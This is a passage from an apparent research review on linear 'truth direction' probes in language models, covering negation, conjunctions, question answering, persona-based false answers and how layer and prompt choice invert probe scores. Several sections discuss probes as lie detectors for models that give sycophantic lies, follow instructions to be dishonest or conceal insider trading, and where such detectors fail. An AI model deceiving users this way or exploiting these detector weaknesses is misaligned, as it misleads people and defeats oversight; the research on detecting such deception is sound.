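A probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has so many free parameters that it might construct a truth direction the model itself lacks. To check this, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, trained probes on 70% of the animal statements and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. With the real weights, it was 1.0 for all four. The 0.58 is consistent with chance, because the test set would have held only about 49 statements, which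 gives a standard error of about 0.08.

The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training. This could be association rather than truth, because a model also learns from text that "salmon" goes with "fish". The control used a random split of a single dataset, where a probe for association would do as well as a probe for truth. Only the negation test separates the two, and Llama-3.1-8B passed it on four of six topics.

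### Statements with "and" and "or"

For compound statements, Bao and colleagues instead trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, from all six topics, and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined with "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic and for both connectives. The probes did noticeably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

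Models' answers support this suggestion. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked several instruction-tuned models to label such statements "True" or "False". The table shows the percentage the models labeled correctly under a neutral prompt.

| Model | Conjunctions | Disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95 | 90 |
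| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 81 |
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90 | 55 |

About half the disjunctions are true, so the smaller Llama model and both Qwen models did little better than guessing.

Models' activations may hold more information than their answers reveal. Long and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on 14 other datasets, made up of conjunctions and disjunctions for each of the six topics and two collections of miscellaneous claims. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TTPD averaged 85.6% accuracy. Assuming that all 14 datasets count equally, it must have averaged at least 66% on the six with disjunctions, even if it was perfect on the other eight. The model's own answers were right 53% of the time.

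The average at layer 12 was lower, at 69.8%. Marks and Tegmark had noticed that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than simpler statements do. The layer that suits simple statements may therefore be too early for compound ones.

Wording does not explain probes' success on conjunctions and disjunctions. Garg trained classifiers on the text of Marks and Tegmark's compound statements, and the classifiers reached only 56% accuracy on conjunctions and 53% on disjunctions. A probe that does much better must be using something the model has learned. It is still unclear whether the probe is using the truth of the whole statement or only the truth of its halves.

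### What AUROC can hide: an illustration

A hypothetical probe counts how many halves of a compound statement are true and ignores the connective. The table shows how it would score two balanced datasets, in which each half of a statement is independently true with probability 1/√2 for conjunctions and 1 − 1/√2 for disjunctions.

| True halves | Share of conjunctions | Whole conjunction | Share of disjunctions | Whole disjunction |
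|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | false | 50% | false |
| 1 | 41.4% | false | 41.4% | true |
| 2 | 50% | true | 8.6% | true |

Within each set, every true statement scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1 on both sets, even though the probe computes neither "and" nor "or".

AUROC barely reflects this even when the two sets are pooled. The probe ranks every true-false pair correctly except for ties between a true disjunction and a false conjunction that each have one true half. These ties make up 17% of all true-false pairs, and each counts as half, so the AUROC is still 0.91. Accuracy shows the problem more clearly, because no single cutoff can give the probe more than 79% on the pooled set.

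A slightly better probe would avoid even this by adding 1 to the score of every statement containing "or", so that all true statements scored at least 2 and all false ones at most 1. A linear probe therefore needs only two signals, a count and a marker for the connective, to label every conjunction and disjunction correctly. No weighted sum of association and polarity can do the same for negation. Compound statements of this kind are thus an easier test than they look, and easier than negated statements.

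A simpler probe might use only the last half of the statement, which is nearest to the token that the probe reads. The last half is always true in a true conjunction and is false in 58.6% of false ones. If we pick one true and one false conjunction at random, this probe ranks them correctly in 58.6% of cases and scores them equally in the rest. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives an AUROC of 0.79, well above the pass mark of 0.5.

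The way the datasets are built could also explain part of a small gap between "and" and "or". As Long and colleagues explain, Bürger and colleagues built most of their disjunctions around one subject, which the second half calls "it". One false example places the city of Korla in either Azerbaijan or Russia. Bao and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the full subject, to match the conjunctions, but both halves still concern the same subject. At most one half can then be true, and in a true disjunction the true half comes last only 50% of the time. The last-half probe would have an AUROC of 0.75 on these disjunctions, slightly below its 0.79 on conjunctions. This can't fully explain the gap on the three topics, since the disjunctions about cities and inventors follow the same pattern and showed no such clear gap.

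Poulis and colleagues ran a stricter test, using statements that don't become true just because more of their parts are true. One example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on simple affirmative sentences transferred well to conjunctions but poorly to these statements. A probe that added up matching pairs would produce this result, but it could also reflect how hard the statements are for the model. Even a probe trained on them had an AUROC of only 0.82, and Poulis and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of steps needed to check the claim.

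### Questions with answers

People ask chatbots questions more often than they show them statements, so Bao and colleagues also tested their probes on question-and-answer pairs. They again used Llama-3.1-8B and trained the probes only on simple statements.

One test used 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and paired each question with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Each text ended with a letter, as in "Answer: B", whereas in training the probes had read the end of a sentence. The other test used trivia questions from TriviaQA, each with 20 answers that the model itself had generated. All the probes beat chance on both tests, and they usually did better when the prompt began with a few worked examples.

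On MMLU, the probes gave nearly the same results with five correct examples as with two correct and three wrong ones. They evidently responded to the last answer rather than to the general accuracy of the text, as a lie detector should.

More surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU itself did worse on MMLU than those trained on simple statements. Bao and colleagues don't explain this in detail. One possibility is that Llama-3.1-8B lacks the knowledge to answer many MMLU questions. In those cases, its activations cannot match the label, so the probe is trained partly on noise. Simple statements such as "A salmon is a fish" are less likely to cause this problem because they are surely within the model's knowledge.

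The probes could succeed on most of these questions by detecting association, because a correct answer is usually more closely related to the question than a wrong one. BoolQ is a better test. Each item has a passage and a yes-or-no question, and answering "no" reverses the claim in the question much as "not" reverses a sentence. The probes also transferred to BoolQ, and to science questions and news summaries where the answer depends on a text in the prompt. So they respond at least partly to whether an answer fits its context, even though they were trained on facts about the world. This is useful for detecting bad summaries but would be a weakness in a detector for false statements, because an answer can agree with a false passage.

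Transfer was weaker on MMLU and TriviaQA than on the logical forms. Poulis and colleagues suggest this is because the questions take more steps to check, but they also mention the wider range of subjects and ambiguous questions as possible explanations.

### Using a probe to filter answers

Bao and colleagues then used the support vector machine to filter the model's answers to TriviaQA questions, keeping only those to which it assigned a probability above 0.5 of being true. The filter kept 80.26% of the answers and raised the proportion that were correct from 55.29% to 64.06%.

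These percentages imply the following for every 1,000 answers:

| | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 514 | 39 |
| Wrong | 288 | 159 |

The filter rejects only 7% of the correct answers, but it lets through nearly two thirds of the wrong ones. Its rejections are more reliable than its approvals. About four in five rejected answers are wrong, but so are more than a third of the approved ones.

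Some of this is due to the cutoff. A probe that accepts 80% of answers when 55% are correct accepts too many, and a higher cutoff would remove more errors but also more correct answers. Bao and colleagues chose this probe partly because its probabilities were the best calibrated, meaning that close to 80% of answers given a probability of 0.8 should be correct. They did not compare the filter with simpler ones, such as keeping the answer that the model gives most often.

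### Is TTPD needed in capable models?

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their main experiments for two reasons. First, TTPD is meant to handle the difference between the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general one. They had found that the two directions become more consistent as models improve, so they expected TTPD to have no advantage in a capable model. Second, when they ran it on BoolQ and several other tests, its scores were distributed much like those of the mass-mean probe.

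The first reason is sound for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct if all six of its passes were by wide margins. It is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in most of their experiments, which failed the negation test on two topics.

The second reason has little to do with model capability. TTPD was unnecessary in the question-answering tests because the training data contained every statement and its negation. With this balance, the mass-mean direction is the same as t_G, as the formulas for 2024 show, so TTPD and the mass-mean probe should behave alike in any model, weak or strong.

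Balanced training data helps logistic regression less. In the tests by Long and colleagues, logistic regression averaged 74.9% at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under the neutral prompt, compared with 85.6% for TTPD. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 26, it averaged 68.4%, compared with 86.1% for TTPD. Its results also varied by 4 to 6 points from run to run, while TTPD's varied by less than half a point. The choice of probe therefore still matters in these models when the test data differs from the training data. Long and colleagues did not include the mass-mean probe, which on this reasoning should have come close to TTPD.

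### Training on more than 40 datasets

A year earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had varied the task rather than the logical form of short statements. They collected 49 datasets, including trivia, summaries and descriptions of structured data, each with correct and incorrect responses. They trained probes on 41 and tested them on the other eight, which covered three kinds of task that the training data lacked.

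They first trained probes on Llama-2-7B-Chat without the mixture, using only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.

| Method | TruthfulQA only: same dataset | TruthfulQA only: eight others | 41 datasets: eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

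The probes trained on one dataset did worse on other datasets than asking the model whether the answer was correct, but those trained on 41 datasets did better than asking. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks. The number of examples mattered much less, and ten per dataset, about 400 in all, worked about as well as 800.

Accuracy was again higher with stronger models. The mass-mean probe reached 73.9% on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 77.1% on Mistral-7B. But prompting the 13B model to judge answers already gave 72.7% accuracy, so the probe added only about one point for that model.

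This seems to conflict with the results of Bao and colleagues, whose probes needed only six topics of simple statements to transfer to MMLU and TriviaQA. Two differences may explain it. TruthfulQA is an unusual training set because its wrong answers are often common misconceptions. A probe could learn to distinguish careful answers from popular ones, which would be of little use on trivia. Simple statements in both polarities don't have this bias. The measurements also differ. Liu and colleagues report accuracy with a fixed cutoff at zero, and a shift in all the scores can lower that accuracy without changing the ranking. Without an AUROC, we can't tell how much of the fall from 77% to 51% came from the direction and how much from the cutoff.

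Liu and colleagues treat 70% as a sign that one universal boundary between true and false exists, though it is below the 77.7% they got by fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers. They did not vary polarity systematically, so the result is evidence for varied training data in general but not specific evidence about negation.

### When the false statement comes early in a conversation

All these probes read the last token, and in all the tests so far the claim to be judged was at or near the end. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also tested claims that came earlier, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They put 5,202 true and false statements, affirmative and negated, into three formats of short conversation that end with the assistant stating the claim. They then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the claim.

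Probes trained on the bare statements transferred well to the short conversations and very poorly to the longer ones. TTPD failed similarly. Probes trained on short conversations did no better on the longer ones, so the change from statements to dialogue did not cause the failure. The cutoff did not cause it either, since Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had centered the activations for every format and topic.

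They suspected that after some small talk, the last token carries little information about the earlier claim. So they ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly, though performance on short ones fell slightly. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from ending every text the same way and the rest from asking about lies. Experiments in 2026 showed that instructions asking about a single statement also change truth directions.

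A simpler remedy may be to read the activation at the end of each claim. Later tokens cannot affect that activation, so the probe would give a false claim the same score whether the conversation stopped there or continued. This suggests that the failure comes from where the probe reads, not from the truth direction. The drawback is that a person or program would have to find the end of every claim before the probe could check it, while the added phrase needs only one reading at the very end.

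## 2025 and 2026: doubts that a direction shared across logical forms is a general one

By 2025, directions fitted on affirmative and negated statements had also worked, with varying success, on conjunctions, answers to questions and lies in short conversations. Six studies give reasons to doubt that such a direction is general. Each varies something that earlier training data had mostly held constant: the available labels, the text before the statement, the statement's spelling, who wrote it, the kind of truth it expresses, or the role the model is playing. Marks's results on exclusive-ors had already shown that a feature held constant in training can reverse a probe's scores when it varies later.

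### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two answers has to classify everything that isn't true as false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a model may have learned nothing that supports either a statement or its negation. They count a statement as "neither" when the support from the model's knowledge doesn't pass a threshold for either one.

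The three datasets cover cities, medicines and word meanings, and contain 22,655 simple statements in all. About half of the statements contain "not", and none joins two claims with "and" or "or". Statements labelled "neither" true nor false use made-up names generated from the letter patterns of real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Adding "not" to such a statement leaves its label unchanged.

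Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They let mass-mean and TTPD probes abstain by adding conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to determine which labels are plausible for a new statement. A statement counted as "neither" unless exactly one of the labels "true" and "false" was plausible. Even so, these probes often confidently labelled statements with invented names as true or false, and they transferred poorly from one dataset to another.

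Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, sAwMIL, did better in both respects. It combines three linear classifiers, for "true", "false" and "neither", and uses every token instead of just the last. Training finds the tokens that best distinguish each class, keeps only those in the part that completes the claim (such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"), and fits an ordinary classifier to them.

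The overall scores cover all three classes, so a low one doesn't show that a probe confuses true with false. A probe that separated those two perfectly but never answered "neither" would still misclassify the 41% of word statements that contain invented words. The result for TTPD is therefore more a limit on where one can use the probe than evidence against t_G. A steering test by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad supports this reading. They shifted the activation just before the end of a statement and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The standardized effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the mass-mean probe.

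They also conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because sAwMIL's "true" and "false" directions have an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means that both lie on one line and 2 is the maximum. But a single truth axis could produce much the same result. For example, true statements might sit at 1 on that axis, false ones at −1 and invented ones at 0, while on a second axis, for familiarity, true and false statements sit at 1 and invented ones at −1. With equal numbers in each class, the direction from everything else to "true" is then (1.5, 1), and the one to "false" is (−1.5, 1). Their cosine is about −0.38, even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites on the truth axis.

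The "neither" classifier may therefore be detecting unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may be a poor substitute for facts that a model has not learned, or for claims that depend on context. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) relabels some "neither" statements as true and checks how stable the truth judgments are. Stability was associated with familiarity, so familiarity seems to matter in its own right.

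### Premises placed before a statement

The truth of a claim can depend on the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests probes on claims that follow a premise, using Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. Some claims describe a picture that the model cannot see, and others answer school science questions. The prompt labels each quoted premise "correct" or "incorrect", so negation is expressed by "incorrect" rather than "not". None of the tests targets "and" or "or".

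The table gives average scores for claims that follow from their premises. The probe is a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B, trained on examples with affirmed premises.

| Text before the claim | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Premise, called correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Premise, called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |

A model could handle premises consistently in two ways. It could accept the text's verdict on the premise, in which case a rejected premise should not make the claim more probable than no premise at all. Or it could use its own estimate of whether the premise is true, in which case "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference. The science scores are nearer to the first pattern and the picture scores to the second. But a model can't independently judge a premise about a picture it can't see, so a score of 0.81 for claims such as "The children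 are wet", after the text has rejected "Four children are playing in some water", looks like another failure on negation.

Irrelevant text also moved the scores. Schouten and colleagues divided each such change by the premise effect, the change that the real premise causes:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h),

where p(h) is the score of the claim alone and p(h; q⁺) is its score after the affirmed premise. For the probe in the table, random characters had 0.52 times the effect of the real premise on science questions and 0.57 times on pictures. Unrelated premises had 0.58 and 0.72 times the effect. When the training data contained no premises, random characters moved the scores about as much as real premises did.

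A detector that checks claims about a document needs to be sensitive to context, so this sensitivity is not in itself a defect. The error scores count movement in either direction, so they do not show that irrelevant text makes claims look true. The training data never included a rejected premise. The argument for mixing polarities suggests adding some, but Schouten and colleagues did not try this. Instruction tuning may also help, since it made OLMo's later layers more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or rejected the premise.

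Their intervention is evidence for truth directions. When they moved the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B backwards along a probe's direction, the scores of claims that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of claims that contradicted them rose. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it relates one statement to another.

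### Misspelled, reordered and translated statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), translating the text into French and Spanish, and negating it. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three question-and-answer datasets, but did not specifically test "and" or "or". The ten models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

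Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset to find out whether true and false statements were still separable at all, whereas most of the studies so far tested transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements was at least 0.96 for every method. It fell as the alterations made the text less predictable to the model. MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form showed a similar decline, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the fall. Greater model size did not prevent the decline either, and Llama-3.1-70B lost separability fastest with the neural-network probe.

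Negation was the exception, because the neural-network probe did as well on negated statements as on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe, not the model's representations. Bao and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. The two-direction account is consistent with both results, because a probe trained on negated statements can separate true from false along t_G − t_P even if t_G is zero. Haller and colleagues therefore showed that truth can be read from the model's representations of negated statements, but not that it lies along a direction shared with affirmative statements.

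Typos could reduce separability simply because the model doesn't recognize the misspelled city, and so cannot tell which country it is in, however robust its knowledge of that city. This fits the finding that, as the text became less predictable, performance fell more when the model was asked directly than when probes were used. The effect of translation is harder to explain away, because translation reduced separability without making the text measurably less predictable. Errors by the translation software may account for part of that loss.

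Even if truth representations depend on familiar wording, probes use more than the wording itself. Garg trained a classifier on only the wording of Marks and Tegmark's affirmative and negated city statements, and it scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Mass-mean probes trained on the same statements scored 0.96 on Llama-2-13B and 0.99 on Llama-2-70B.

### The truth of an input and the correctness of an output

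In most of these experiments, the model reads statements chosen by a researcher. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead had models answer questions and trained probes to predict whether the answers were right. This is a different task, because a model is likely to know different things about its own wrong answers than about false statements it reads.

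| Text | Typical false or wrong example | What the activations might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the model reads | "Paris is in Australia" | A conflict with what the model has learned |
| The model's sincere answer | A wrong year for an obscure event | Low confidence, or nothing |
| The model's lie | A denial of something it knows | A conflict with what the model has learned |

When a model gives a wrong year by mistake, that year was probably the best answer it had, so even a probe that perfectly read what the model represents as true might well classify it as true. To predict the error, a probe would need to detect signs of uncertainty, which may differ from task to task. They might include an unfamiliar name in trivia or a slip in an intermediate step in arithmetic. This may be why the filter that Bao and colleagues built from a truth probe let through nearly two thirds of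 a model's wrong trivia answers.

Azizian and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model graded the answers. They trained logistic regression probes on the activations at or just before the token that ends each answer. The probes transferred well between similar trivia datasets but poorly to biology and mathematics. The study did not vary polarity or test compound statements.

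Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call nearly orthogonal. That is a loose standard in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines for three other question sets in five models, with none above 0.31 and most below 0.17 in absolute value.

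Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on a mix of six tasks and tested them on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. A more flexible probe, with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing between them, did no better. The strictest method of setting cautious cutoffs reduced the average share of wrong answers that the probe accepted from 34% to 9%, but the share of correct answers it accepted also fell, from 52% to 24%.

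Ying and colleagues offer the best reply to the geometric part of this argument. They found pairs of probes with cosines near zero that nevertheless transferred almost perfectly. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues replace it with

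cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Take two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and activations whose variance is 1 in the first dimension and 0.0001 in the others. The ordinary cosine is 0.1, but the new measure is above 0.999, because the probes disagree only where almost nothing varies.

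Across pairs of datasets, the new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on that kind of data is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. The measure is a good correction to the ordinary cosine, but it is mostly another way of measuring how well a probe transfers.

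It also does not address the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues observed. Harder tasks may have contributed to those failures, as Poulis and colleagues later argued for truth directions. When Azizian and colleagues trained a single probe on all seven tasks, however, it performed nearly as well as the specialized probes. Mixed training helped much less on a task outside the mixture than on the tasks in it.

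### Directions from general to specialized

Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern with statements and lies. They argue that truth directions form a spectrum, from those that work on many kinds of truth to those that work on one. They mainly tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others.

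Transfer failed for two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science or mathematics question, then switched to a different answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred it. The other kind began with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues reversed the labels here, counting a true statement as a lie because it went against the instruction. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. Probes trained on the reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths.

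A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even when probes trained on single domains fail to find it. But this direction has to score "Paris is in France" as honest after a request for a fact and as a lie after an instruction to be dishonest, so it can't be a direction for literal truth. A probe that detected compliance with the prompt would get both right, so compliance may be part of what this direction measures.

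Ying and colleagues also separated general from specialized directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what remained. Five directions found this way worked across the domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test about concealing insider trading. After removing these five, and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they could still train probes that worked well on one domain but performed near chance on the others. Post-training widened some of the gaps between domains. Probes trained on facts, logic, fiction and definitions had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

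These experiments provide little evidence about polarity. Ying and colleagues had a language model write false versions of true claims by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. As a result, "not" appears mainly in false statements, such as "Peter Pan cannot fly", and true negated statements are scarce outside the ethics set. A probe could gain accuracy by using negation as a sign of falsehood, and testing transfer among these datasets would not reveal this. The experiments also do not systematically compare "and" with "or".

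A direction fitted on both affirmative and negated statements can be quite stable for plain factual statements. In *Social Priors*, a general truth direction fitted once on Qwen3-32B kept an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements in 15 models, and fine-tuning did not degrade it. However, with false positives limited to 1%, the median true-positive rate was only 50%.

### Personas with false beliefs

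von Klinski and colleagues, who include Bürger, tested what happens when a model plays a character that rejects established facts. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. For each question they kept a correct answer from the default assistant and a false one from the persona.

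At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona's prompt without using the answer. In a stricter test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with one other property, such as compliance with an instruction. In one example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is written "(13)" and the wrong one "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

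The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first three rows use statements about cities and Spanish words in both polarities.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat format plus forced-opposite questions | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

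Training on both polarities did not prevent near-total inversion on the compliance test. The earlier formula shows why. Let C be +1 for a text that complies with the prompt and −1 for one that does not, and let the probe's score be αT + βA + γC. After "Please state a fact", a true statement complies and a false one does not, whether or not it contains "not", so C = T throughout the training data. Balancing the polarities removes the advantage of using association, but truth and compliance remain indistinguishable. In the compliance test C = −T, so the score becomes (α − γ)T if association has no effect, and the probe ranks the answers backwards when γ is larger than α.

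As a remedy, von Klinski and colleagues extended the logic of adding negated statements by adding questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. One prompt requires the answer "No" to every question and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, so the answer that follows the instruction is false. Counting only "Yes" and "No", the models gave more than 99% of the probability to the answer that followed the instruction, so these examples separate truth from likelihood as well as from obedience.

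Forced-opposite questions made up a third of the training data. A mass-mean probe would therefore keep a third of the unwanted component, just as it would keep part of one when too few training statements are negated. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can in principle discard all of it. They call for training data in which truth is uncorrelated with confounding concepts in general, which makes polarity one of several properties to vary.

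Von Klinski and colleagues define lies against the default assistant's beliefs because users see the same false content whether or not the model is playing a character. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther is acting, not lying, and that a probe which follows the character's beliefs has made no mistake. The objection doesn't apply to the compliance test, where 7 + 6 is 13 and the model isn't playing a character. They designed the new training data to defeat the confounders in their own tests, so the perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. The persona results are more independent evidence, although they also set truth against obedience and don't test conjunctions or disjunctions.

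The new probe, which was also trained on chemical symbols, averaged at least 0.90 on both persona tests in all three models. Its lowest score was 0.693, on Gemma 3 with the persona of a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On Gemma 4, the probe that used the follow-up question "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all the confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Some other feature must have reversed its scores, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

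## 2026: how the direction changes with layer, prompt and post-training

Training a truth probe requires choosing a layer, a prompt to put around the statement and a version of the model. Most earlier studies fixed all three. In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of four models, with and without a question in the prompt. In November, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam compared six base models with their post-trained versions in *Represented but misread*. In both studies, probes trained on affirmative sentences classified negated ones correctly under some conditions but swapped true and false under others.

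### Inversion, layer by layer

For their simplest sentences, Poulis and colleagues used Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, with 1,594 each in affirmative, negated and conjoined form. They trained each probe on 70% of a set and tested it on the rest or on another set.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 8 onward. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle of the network ranked negated statements well. The model, training sentences and probe type were the same throughout, so changing the layer alone can reverse how a probe ranks negated statements.

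They also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along the general direction, t_G, and the polarity-sensitive one, t_P.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.09 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P's share |

If these shares reflect the squared lengths of the two vectors, then under the a² − b² rule an affirmative probe should stop inverting negated statements roughly where the two shares are equal. That fits the inversion up to layer 10 and the good transfer afterwards. At layer 7, t_P would be about twice as long as t_G (√(0.38/0.09) ≈ 2). The match can only be approximate, because the rule is exact for mass-mean probes and these were logistic regressions.

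Marks and Tegmark had already seen the two axes rotate towards each other between layers. The new measurements cover this change across the whole network and its effect on a probe's scores.

Poulis and colleagues say that early probes mainly capture "sentence polarity", which is a little misleading. A probe that detected only the presence of "not" would give every affirmative statement one score and every negated statement another, so its AUROC would be 0.5 on both sets. To reach nearly 1 on one set and nearly 0 on the other, a probe must use a signal whose relation to truth reverses between the sets, such as association.

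They conclude that the plane spanned by t_G and t_P is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues had probed LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where the two directions are equally strong in this closely related model. They would have found mostly t_P a few layers earlier and mostly t_G a few layers later.

This is a good objection to treating the plane as fixed, but it does little harm to TTPD, which discards t_P and classifies with t_G, which is strong in later layers. It does suggest that layer 12 was early for a probe. When Long and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 14 on simple statements and at layer 16 on conjunctions, disjunctions and miscellaneous facts.

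A probe also has to be used at the layer where it was trained, at least early in the network. For simple factual statements, the directions found in late layers resemble one another but differ from those found in early layers.

### How "not" reaches the last token

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the change happens around these layers. The researchers gave models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the negated word very early. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the activation over "amphibian" whether the word was negated.

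The last token gets the combined meaning later. Zhou and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to most earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, and accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the blocked layers were around layer 14. They also translated into words the vectors that the attention modules add to the last token. When the prompt contained "not a gas", the added vector favored "solid". In more than 80% of the prompts, at least one layer between 10 and 18 favored a word related to the negated concept, according to labels from another language model.

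Truth probes usually read the last token. Before the combined meaning reaches it, that token may carry the association between the two names and a separate signal that the sentence contains "not". This would produce a strong t_P and a weak t_G, as Poulis and colleagues found at layer 7. Nobody has tested this link directly, and the two studies used different sentences and different versions of the model.

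The difficulty with negation is probably in combining "not" with the fact, rather than in recognizing that a sentence contains "not". In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), middle-layer probes identified polarity with perfect accuracy in several multilingual models, and probes trained in one language usually worked in another.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

So far the model's input had been only a statement. Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the word "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes at the final token. For affirmative, negated and conjoined statements, the new truth directions were almost orthogonal to the ones found without a prompt. Different wordings of the question produced directions very similar to one another.

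Several control experiments help to identify the cause:

| Text around the statement | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| Question before, "Answer:" after | Very different from the one without a prompt |
| Question before, "Answer." after | Nearly the same as with "Answer:" |
| Question before, nothing after | Close to the one without a prompt |
| "Green table running bright." before, "Answer:" after | Different, but less so than with the question |
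| "Read the following sentence." before, "Answer:" after | Different, but less so than with the question |

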